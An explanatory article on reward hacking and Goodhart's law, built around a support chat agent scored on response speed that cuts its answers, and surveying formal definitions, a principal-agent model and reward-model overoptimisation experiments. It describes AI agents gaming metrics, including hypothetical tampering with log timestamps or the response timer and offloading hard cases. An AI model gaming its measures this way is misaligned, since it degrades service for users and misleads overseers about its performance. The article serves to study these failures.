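# When an AI agent is optimised for one metric: response speed, short answers and lost users

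## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as answering customers, looking up orders or issuing refunds. Companies usually judge their agents by metrics, and an agent that gets very good at improving one metric can make the service worse. Suppose a company scores its support chat agent on how quickly it replies. The replies shrink from a few paragraphs to a sentence or two, and the average response time on the company's dashboard improves. But the short replies leave out steps that customers need, and over the following months more customers than usual cancel.

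This story makes three claims:

- Rewarding speed produces short answers.
- Short answers are worse answers.
- Worse answers make users leave.

Any one of these could be false while the other two are true. Rewarding speed might not shorten answers if the agent has another way to be fast. Short answers might be just as good, or better, if the long ones were mostly padding. Chatbots do pad their answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists excessive length under the most common type of bad habit that models pick up in training. Users who get worse answers might stay because they have paid for the year or because the competitor's bot is no better.

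The full chain is an illustration, as there seems to be no verified public case in which one system went from a speed score to short answers to lost users. The evidence covers individual links in different systems. For example, good evidence that short answers are worse does not show whether anyone cancels because of them.

### The terms

A proxy metric is a number that people measure and optimise in place of what they actually want, which is the true objective. In the example, the proxy metric is response time and the true objective is a useful answer at an acceptable wait. Server logs record response time but not whether an answer was useful, so the company uses response time instead.

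A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does. For a language model, the policy is the learned likelihood of giving each possible reply to a given message. An agent can have the policy "Answer in one sentence and stop" even though nobody wrote it down.

Reward hacking means raising the reward or the metric in a way that does not serve the true objective, as when the support agent gets faster by leaving out the instructions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition, which works by comparing policies in pairs. Write J_proxy(A) for the average score of policy A on the proxy metric, and J_true(A) for its average score on the true objective. The two measures are "hackable" if the agent has some pair of policies A and B available for which

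J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

Suppose policy A takes 12 seconds per reply and solves 80 out of 100 customers' problems, while policy B takes 1.2 seconds and solves 50. Switching from A to B looks like an improvement if we measure only speed, but it makes the agent less useful, so speed and usefulness are a hackable pair. This is true before any training, because hackability depends on the two measures and the available policies. Reward hacking happens if the agent then switches to B.

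Terms in this area overlap. Wang and colleagues list "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" among those with the same or nearly the same meaning. "Reward tampering" is a narrower term, which Skalse and colleagues use for the special case where an agent corrupts the process that produces its score. A support agent that edited the timestamps in the log would be tampering, but one that writes curt replies would not be, because it leaves the timestamps alone and its replies really are fast.

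Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy metric past the point where the true objective starts to fall, which implies that the early optimisation was fine. If the agent cuts its answers from 600 words to 300, customers may well be happier because they wait less and read less filler. If it then cuts them from 300 to 60, the refund instructions disappear. Response time improves throughout, so the company can't tell from the response-time chart alone when the cuts started to hurt customers.

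Overoptimisation is different from overfitting, though people sometimes confuse the two. Lambert explains the difference in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on training models from human feedback. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised model has really improved at what it was trained to do, but that was never quite the right goal. The usual check for overfitting therefore won't help. If the company tries its curt agent on a thousand new customers and measures response time again, the agent will pass.

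The claim is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it this way in 1997, but the economist Charles Goodhart had made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy, where he noticed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Before the company scored anyone on speed, a fast reply was a decent sign of good service, since it usually meant a short queue and a question the agent could handle easily. Once the company rewards speed, fast replies also come from an agent that has stopped explaining things, so the company can no longer learn much about its service from a low response time.

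### Why length is the easy lever

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each takes about as long as the last. So the time to a complete answer follows a simple formula, which Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for its cloud customers, gives in nearly this form:

response time ≈ start-up delay + (number of tokens ÷ tokens per second)

Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed for a large model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched in 2026. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write and a 60-token one takes 1.2. A start-up delay of half a second brings the totals to 12.5 and 1.7 seconds, so cutting the answer to a tenth of its length makes the reply about seven times faster, with no new hardware or engineering.

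Answer length is the easiest part of the formula to change. OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, a guide for developers, gives the rule of thumb that halving the output may roughly halve the wait, while halving the prompt may save only 1 to 5 percent. It also lists many ways for engineers to speed up a system without changing the answer, such as running steps in parallel or replacing several calls to the model with one. A model in training can't install faster chips or redesign the software around it, but it can change what it writes.

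Not every token reaches the customer. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service bot that fills in a form about each message (the customer's mood, the type of problem and so on) before it replies. Shortening the names of the form's fields removes 19 tokens, which could save up to a second on GPT-4, an older and slower model, and no customer would notice the shorter names. But OpenAI warns that shrinking the names further, to single characters, may start to hurt the responses, so not all hidden tokens can be cut safely.

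An agent can also save time without shortening its visible answer. It can reason less before answering, or skip looking up the customer's order, since each extra request adds a delay. An agent under pressure to be fast might keep its replies at full length but check fewer facts. A test of the link between speed and short answers that only counts words in the replies would miss this.

Token counts make it easy to tell whether a system has become faster or is just giving shorter answers. Microsoft advises its customers never to read a response time without the token count, because five seconds for 2,000 tokens and five seconds for 50 tokens are very different results. The advice is meant to stop engineers from mistaking long answers for a slow server, but it also stops them from mistaking short answers for a fast one. If response time and token count both halve, the system hasn't got any faster.

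### Four things people call speed

So far "speed" has meant response time, the time from the user's request to the complete answer. Support teams and engineers use the word for at least three other measures, and an agent would game each of them differently.

Time to first token is how long the user waits before anything appears. According to the IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, it includes network delay, time in the queue and the time the model takes to process the prompt. Most chat products stream their answers, showing each token as soon as it exists. Streaming lets the user see the first token sooner but doesn't change when the last one arrives. The length of the answer has no effect on time to first token, so an agent scored on it has no reason to be brief. The easiest way for it to improve its score would be to open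 every reply with a stock phrase, such as "Thanks for getting in touch!", before doing any work.

Even this measure has two versions for reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, measures the time to the first token of any kind, including reasoning tokens where the service returns them. The firm's *Benchmarking Methodology* also describes time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning. An agent scored on this second measure would score better by reasoning less.

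Handle time, a metric older than chatbots, is the time a human support worker spends on one customer's case. Workers can lower it by ending calls early or transferring difficult ones. It can also rise while the AI agent's numbers improve. If the agent immediately passes every hard case to a person, its own response time looks excellent, but the human workers get only hard cases and take longer on each.

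Time to resolution runs from the customer's first message until the company marks the problem as solved. The obvious way to cheat on this measure is to close unsolved cases, which is presumably why support teams also track how often customers reopen them. EverWorker's *Practical Playbook to Improve AI Performance in Customer Support*, a software vendor's guide, lists the reopen rate as a resolution measure, and handle time and time to first response as efficiency measures.

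Resolution time is the hardest of the four to lower by being curt. A customer who gets a useless answer in 1.2 seconds has to ask again, and four rounds of that can easily take longer than one good answer. So the agent in the example could improve its response time while worsening its resolution time. Faster resolution may not conflict much with quality. Anthropic's *Assembled transforms support operations with Claude* reports that cases solved per hour rose 54 percent at the clothing retailer Honeylove after it brought in an AI support tool, while customer satisfaction with the AI's responses rose 18 percent. That is a marketing page, so it deserves little weight, but its figures are plausible.

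### How a metric reaches a deployed agent

A company can care about response time without its agent optimising anything. The metric can affect the agent's behaviour in four main ways, which differ in who or what searches for a better score.

The company can use speed as a reward in training. The agent tries out replies, the fast ones score higher, and training makes similar replies more likely. This is the standard setting for reward hacking. The web explainer *Reward Hacking* gives an illustration, not a measured result, in which a penalty on replies over 200 tokens leads to 199-token replies with the useful part cut off.

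The company can also use speed to choose between versions of the agent. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. If the team runs a test every two weeks for a year and always keeps the faster version, the agent's answers may gradually get shorter even though nobody ever trained it on speed. Here the optimiser is the team's selection process. Skalse and colleagues wrote with training in mind, but their definition of "optimising" covers any search that produces a series of policies and tends towards higher proxy scores, which includes a year of A/B tests.

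An agent can pick up speed as a goal from its context, the text it reads while it works. The instructions might include "keep average response time under two seconds", or the software might show the agent its running average after each reply. The agent can then work towards the number even though no training takes place. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) argue in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that this is the same failure as reward hacking in training. A task description never captures everything the user meant, and the easiest plan that satisfies its literal wording may be one the user would have rejected.

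Finally, the operator can just change a setting. Anthropic advises developers of time-sensitive applications to run a small model at low effort, and OpenAI offers token caps and controls for reasoning and verbosity. Telling a model to answer in "under 20 words", as OpenAI's latency guide suggests, arguably belongs here too. The operator has already decided that the answers will be short, so the agent has nothing to work out, even though the wording resembles an instruction of the previous kind.

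An operator's setting can make answers worse. Microsoft notes, for example, that a token cap may cut a response off partway. But there a person has traded length for speed. The agent hasn't found a shortcut, and no process has selected it for finding one. So if a company caps its bot at 60 tokens and customers complain, that is some evidence that short answers are worse, but no evidence that rewarding an agent for speed would have made its answers short.

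## Theory: why rewarding speed alone lowers quality

The economists Holmström and Milgrom studied this problem in human workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked why employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage when standard theory suggested that firms should tie pay to results. Their explanation was that most jobs involve several tasks, and the firm can measure some of them much better than others.

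A human support worker can put effort into speed, which her company measures, and into thoroughness, which it doesn't. On a fixed wage she does a reasonable amount of both, given the model's assumption that people do some work without a bonus. If the company then starts paying a bonus for fast replies, she puts more effort into speed. This makes effort on thoroughness more tiring, so she does less of it, and her replies become faster but less thorough.

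The best size for the bonus follows from this. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of unpredictable pay, which lowers it further, the rule for each extra hour of effort on speed is:

best bonus = value of that hour − (hours of thoroughness lost × value of an hour of thoroughness)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an extra hour spent on speed is worth $30 to the company and an extra hour spent on thoroughness is worth $50. If each extra hour on speed takes 0.4 hours away from thoroughness, the best bonus is $10, a third of what speed alone would justify. If it takes away 0.6 hours, the best bonus is zero, and the company should pay a fixed wage even if it can measure speed perfectly and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

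An AI agent isn't paid and doesn't get tired, but the comparison mostly holds. The weight trainers put on speed in the reward works like the bonus, and tokens work like effort, because every token used to explain the refund delays the end of the reply. So a small weight on speed can be better than a large one, and no weight at all can be better still, unless the trainers also find a way to reward usefulness. The comparison is weakest for work that isn't rewarded. A person may stay thorough out of habit or pride, but a model's thoroughness comes only from its earlier training, and more training on speed can weaken it.

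### When the score leaves something out

Holmström and Milgrom asked how strongly to reward the measured task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when an AI agent optimises an incomplete score and nobody ever corrects it. They make these assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
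- The agent's score counts some of the attributes and omits the rest.
- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest possible value.
- The agent keeps raising its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement into the score. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so at that limit, raising one means lowering another. Total value, the sum of all four, peaks at 20 when each attribute is 5. The score is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a total value of only 14.1. When the researchers simulated a system that started with high diversity and well-being, total value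 rose for a while, levelled off and then fell quickly.

The milder of the two results they prove is that if the agent settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

The stronger result is that the outcome can become arbitrarily bad. For any level of human value we call "barely acceptable", one of the possible states that are at least that good has the highest score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state and spending the freed resources on a scored one gives a higher score than any acceptable state can reach. An agent that keeps raising its score will therefore eventually reach an unacceptable state. This guarantee needs two further conditions. Changing the world far enough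 in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

An agent scored on speed clearly meets the assumptions about attributes and omission, since customers want complete and correct answers as well as fast ones. It meets the resource assumption only partly, because completeness competes with speed, but an agent that pads its answers can cut the padding without making anyone worse off. The assumption of endless optimisation is usually false, because training runs and A/B tests end.

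How bad things can get depends mostly on whether the harm from a poor answer has a limit. In ordinary customer support it does, because a customer who gets a useless answer can phone the company or go elsewhere. The stronger result, that harm can grow without limit, therefore doesn't apply there. The milder result, that rewarding speed alone lowers quality, still applies because the fastest possible reply is an empty one.

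Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be prevented if the agent has to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, because any gain in the score is then a real gain. Companies do something similar with guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while the team improves the main metric. But a guardrail only protects what it measures, and the omitted attributes are often ones nobody knows how to measure. Their other remedy is for people to keep revising the score as the agent works, which helps as long as the agent changes things slowly enough for people to react.

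### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the argument works, and they are not estimates for any real product.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length, n tokens:

quality = 1 − exp(−n/200)

Under this formula each extra token adds less than the one before. The first 200 tokens bring quality to 0.63, and the next 200 add only 0.23. The agent writes 50 tokens a second, and each second of waiting costs the customer 0.02, so (ignoring the start-up delay)

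value to the customer = quality − 0.02 × (n/50).

One more token is worth writing if it adds more quality than the 0.0004 lost to waiting. The two are equal at about 505 tokens, so that is the best length. Let monthly churn, the share of users who leave each month, be 0.12 − 0.10 × value.

| Answer length | Response time | Quality | Value to customer | Monthly churn | Users left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
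| 900 tokens | 18 s | 0.99 | 0.63 | 5.7% | 49% |
| 505 tokens | 10.1 s | 0.92 | 0.72 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 200 tokens | 4 s | 0.63 | 0.55 | 6.5% | 45% |
| 50 tokens | 1 s | 0.22 | 0.20 | 10.0% | 28% |

Cutting answers from 900 tokens to 505 loses a little quality but saves eight seconds. Customers are better off overall, and more of them stay. If the company stopped here, scoring the agent on speed would have been a good decision. But the speed score keeps improving as answers get shorter, even though 505 tokens is the best length for customers. Between 505 and about 266 tokens, customers are still better off than they were at 900. Below about 266, they would be better served by the slow agent the company started with.

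Suppose the company runs an A/B test of the 200-token version against the 505-token version for half a month. The time saved is obvious on the first day, because the shorter version replies in 4 seconds instead of 10. The difference in departures is much harder to see. With 1,000 users in each group, about 24 (2.4 percent) leave the longer version and 33 (3.3 percent) leave the shorter one, a difference that could easily be chance. The company would need roughly 6,000 users in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Over a year, though, the gap grows to 10 percentage points.

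The example also makes the test look more effective than it may be, because it assumes that customers react to bad answers immediately. Real customers might put up with several bad answers first, or wait for a contract to run out, in which case even fewer would leave before the test ended.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, each describing a different way a measure can fail. Thomas and Uminsky summarise all four in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

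The worked example is mostly a case of extremal Goodhart, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. Faster replies are better for customers as answers shrink from 900 to 505 tokens, but worse below that. A team that had only seen answers of 500 to 900 tokens would have good data showing that shorter is better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as hard to anticipate because the system's behaviour may change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

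Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't be the best players. The fastest of ten versions of the support agent may likewise be fastest partly because it happened to get easy questions. The worked example leaves out this kind of luck, but a real company's data would include it.

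How much harm this variant does depends on the size of the rare errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak. But if huge errors are common enough compared with excellent results, a higher score among the top scores goes with a worse outcome. This could happen with speed, because the fastest replies in a company's log may well be error messages.

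In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Fast replies used to go with good answers partly because easy questions led to both, and making the agent reply faster doesn't make the questions easier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example that involves long answers instead of short ones. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to score answers) may learn to score length itself, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

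In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. An agent could do this by finding out when the response timer starts and delaying that moment. In the worked example, the service gets worse even though the agent does nothing like this.

### Why a safe proxy is so hard to find

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy metric "unhackable" if, among the available policies, switching to one with a higher average proxy score never lowers the average score on the true objective. Such a proxy would be convenient because no amount of optimisation for it could harm the customer.

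The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If the robot's score counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no increase in the score can leave fewer rooms clean. If the score leaves out the bedroom too, the proxy becomes hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

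In this example the robot simply cleans a room or doesn't. A language model chooses its words with certain probabilities, and it can shift those probabilities by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues prove that once an agent can vary its behaviour this smoothly, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in exactly the same order as the true objective. (The only exceptions are useless: a measure that gives every policy the same score.)

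The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures. Suppose a proxy is unhackable, and take the policy that is best on both the proxy and the true objective and the policy that is worst on both. By choosing between them at random, with different odds, the agent can get any average score from the lowest to the highest. Now suppose another policy, X, ties on the proxy with a mixture that picks the best policy 40 percent of the time, and ties on the true objective with a mixture that picks it 70 percent of the time. Then a mixture that picks it 55 percent of the time beats X on the proxy but is worse than X on the true objective. That would make the proxy hackable, which contradicts the assumption, so X has to tie with the same mixture on both measures. This is true of every policy, so the two measures rank all policies identically.

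Response time doesn't rank policies the way customers would, and neither does a satisfaction survey or nearly anything else a company can measure. Replacing the speed score with a better metric therefore doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe.

The result is less strict if the company only chooses among a few finished versions of the agent. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition. The policies must differ in more than one direction when compared by how often they take each action in each situation. Two versions, for example, differ in only one direction, so a metric that scores them differently ranks them either in the same order as the true objective or in the reverse order.

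The definition may also be too strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It starts with a base policy under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated, and counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking if the new policy does worse on the true objective than the base policy did. In the worked example, going from the 900-token agent to a 300-token agent isn't reward hacking, but going to a 200-token agent is. This test is probably closer to what a company wants to know, but its result depends on the starting point. A company that started with a well-tuned 505-token agent would count every further cut as hacking.

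### Why the true objective rises first and then falls

If nearly every proxy is hackable, one way to stay safe is to optimise the proxy less. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain why the true objective often improves before it gets worse, and use this explanation to work out when to stop optimising.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the policy's coordinates in a space with many dimensions, and the positions of all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's direction shows how much the two disagree.

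Suppose training starts somewhere inside the shape and moves in the direction of the proxy arrow. If the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees, this is also movement along the true arrow, so both scores rise. Eventually the policy hits a wall. For example, once it never uses filler, it can't cut filler any further. To keep improving the proxy, it has to turn and move along the wall. This new direction may point away from the true objective, in which case the true score falls. The policy may hit many walls, and the true score could start to fall after any of these turns.

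Roughly speaking, the support agent can at first get faster by dropping filler. Once the filler is gone, it can get faster only by leaving out things customers need.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small artificial worlds, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. They randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards that disagreed to varying degrees, then optimised the proxies with varying strength. The true score fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Companies don't choose their metrics at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often those metrics fail.

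Their stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two arrows. Training should stop at the first step where

gain in proxy score ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy arrow.

The length of the arrow is the fastest rate at which the proxy can improve. The proxy improves more slowly when the policy slides along a wall, because the policy is no longer moving straight along the arrow. Once the policy has turned far enough, a true arrow that leans the other way by as much as θ would be more than 90 degrees from the direction of travel, and the true score would be falling. The inequality marks that point. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy is improving at less than half its fastest rate.

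In their experiments the rule prevented the fall every time. But it is cautious, and stops when any true objective within the angle might be about to suffer, even if the actual one would have kept improving. On average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of the artificial world. The bigger difficulty for a company is finding θ. If it sets θ too low, the guarantee disappears. To set it properly, the company needs some idea of how far speed departs from usefulness, so it has to measure usefulness, at least on a sample. Karwowski and colleagues suggest expensive methods such as expert judgement, and a company could pay experts to grade a few hundred replies.

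### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI agents. They make the stronger claim that reward hacking is a structural result of scoring an agent on limited measurements, whatever the training method.

They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the score covers only some of them, that the agent responds to its score, and that it has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions. More effort on a dimension always helps, but by less and less. They then treat the agent as if it gave each dimension a weight:

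- measured dimension: λ × (weight in the score) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)
- unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × (true weight)

Here λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much the score, rather than what people actually want, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose speed and completeness each have a true weight of 1. If the score rewards only speed, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, the agent acts as if speed had a weight of 1 and completeness a weight of 0.5. The model fits the speed example if we count each token the agent leaves unwritten as effort spent on speed.

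Wang and Huang's main proof is valid as long as every dimension gets at least some effort. An unmeasured dimension always gets less weight, relative to its true weight, than a measured one, so the agent spends too little effort on it and the overall result falls short of the best possible. But Wang and Huang assume much of this conclusion, because their formula for the weights already puts unmeasured dimensions at a disadvantage. They also accept that the loss shrinks if effort on a measured dimension improves an unmeasured one too.

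An agent counts as distorted if it falls short of the best possible agent, even if it is better than the one the company had before. In the worked example, a 300-token agent falls short of the ideal, but customers still prefer it to the 900-token agent. "Inevitable" reward hacking in this sense therefore doesn't mean that scoring an agent on speed will make the service worse.

Wang and Huang define an index for each dimension, the agent's weight divided by the true weight. Contrary to their claim, an index above 1 doesn't always mean that the agent spends too much effort on that dimension. If another dimension has a much higher index, it can take so much of the limited effort that the first gets too little.

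They also claim that the distortion gets worse as agents gain tools, because the number of things that can go wrong grows faster than anyone can measure them. Their argument that measurement falls behind is plausible. But they assume that less measurement always means more distortion, which their model contradicts. If the score measured nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the agent would divide its effort perfectly, as it does under a fixed wage. They report no experiments, but they suggest testing whether a model given more tools gets worse on unscored qualities.

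### What the theory can't settle

These models explain how rewarding speed could lower quality, and why the decline might come only after a period of real improvement. They can't show how large the effect is in a real product, because that depends on quantities that have to be estimated from data.

Two changes to the worked example show this. If customers minded waiting five times as much, so that the penalty per second was 0.1 instead of 0.02, the best length would drop from 505 tokens to about 183, and the 200-token agent that was driving people away would be close to ideal. If the penalty stayed at 0.02 but customers were locked in, so that monthly churn was 0.07 − 0.01 × value, 46 percent of users would remain after a year with the best answers and 43 percent with the 50-token ones, so the company would barely notice even though the answers were just as bad as before.

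The theory also doesn't determine how short a real agent's answers would become. They might level off at 400 tokens because the reward includes other terms, or because the trainers limit how far the model can move from where it started. They might also shrink straight to one line. Experiments on learned rewards have measured how the true score rises and falls as optimisation continues, but measuring the link between bad answers and lost users requires data on real customers.

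## Experiments on learned rewards: the score rises while quality falls

Response time can be measured exactly, but it leaves out quality. A reward model, the learned scorer that stands in for human judgement in training, is meant to include quality, but its scores are partly wrong. An agent can overoptimise either one. When trained on speed, it neglects whatever the score omits, while a reward model leads it towards answers that the model scores too highly.

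The experiments in this section used reward models, so they don't show the effects of optimising for speed, but they let researchers plot quality against the amount of optimisation. They are also relevant because a company that noticed its speed score didn't measure quality might well try the obvious fix of adding a reward model to the agent's training.

### How a reward model learns

The usual method, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second model then learns to predict thousands of these choices. It is usually a copy of the first, altered so that it outputs a single number, the score, instead of words. The scores turn into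 predictions through this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, it is 73 percent, and at two points higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter.

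People say which answer they prefer, but not why, so features other than length can also mislead a reward model. If the support replies they choose give full refund instructions but happen to open with an apology, the reward model may learn to give points for apologies. An agent in training may then try apologising without giving the instructions.

Engineers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each question without further training, and the system sends the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, engineers train the language model using the reward model's score as the reward. The whole procedure, from collecting human choices to training the agent, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

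Researchers measure how far optimisation has moved a policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For each answer the new policy gives, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and then average over the new policy's answers. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. For best-of-n the value is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which comes to 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, trainers commonly subtract a penalty for it:

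reward in training = reward model's score − penalty weight × KL divergence

The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable.

### A synthetic gold standard

Researchers need human judgements at every stage of optimisation to find the point where quality starts to fall, and these judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model of 1.2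 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model throughout.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score starts at zero. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

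Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

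With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers means generating 6,000 times as many as choosing from 10, and the result is worse. Most of the gain comes early, so a team that stops too soon loses less than one might expect.

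Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

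Using a larger agent didn't delay the fall. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, though, and Lambert lists bigger policies among the ways to reduce overoptimisation.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality by itself. If quality and unrelated errors both follow bell curves and vary equally, each extra point on the proxy still brings an average of half a point of real quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which continued optimisation makes the agent's answers less and less like the ones the reward model learned from, until the scores stop tracking quality.

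### How good is the gold standard?

One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows both the effect and a weakness in how the researchers measured it. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a rambling description of a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, a higher score than the sponge, though few people would agree that it was the better answer.

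Results for single questions are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy's scores and the gold model's, but it can't capture the further gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their reward models may make correlated mistakes. Where the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores, so real overoptimisation could be worse than the curves suggest.

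Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that found a similar result with a test closer to human judgement. Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a chatbot against one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. The chatbot was again checked by a model, but neither reward model had labelled the other's training data.

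### The same fall without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model directly to make the answers people chose more likely relative to the ones they rejected. This leaves no learned scorer to exploit, which gives some reason to hope that the problem goes away.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven settings that allowed the model to move different distances from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with ones from the dataset. As the settings allowed more movement, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell. With the loosest settings, models typically did best after seeing only a quarter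 of the training data and got worse from there. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall.

The reinforcement learning formula from the gold-standard experiment fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result supports the general shape more than the exact formula. The usual training statistics barely tracked the win rate, which is more worrying for anyone running such training, because a team that watched only its training loss would have had little sign that the summaries were getting worse.

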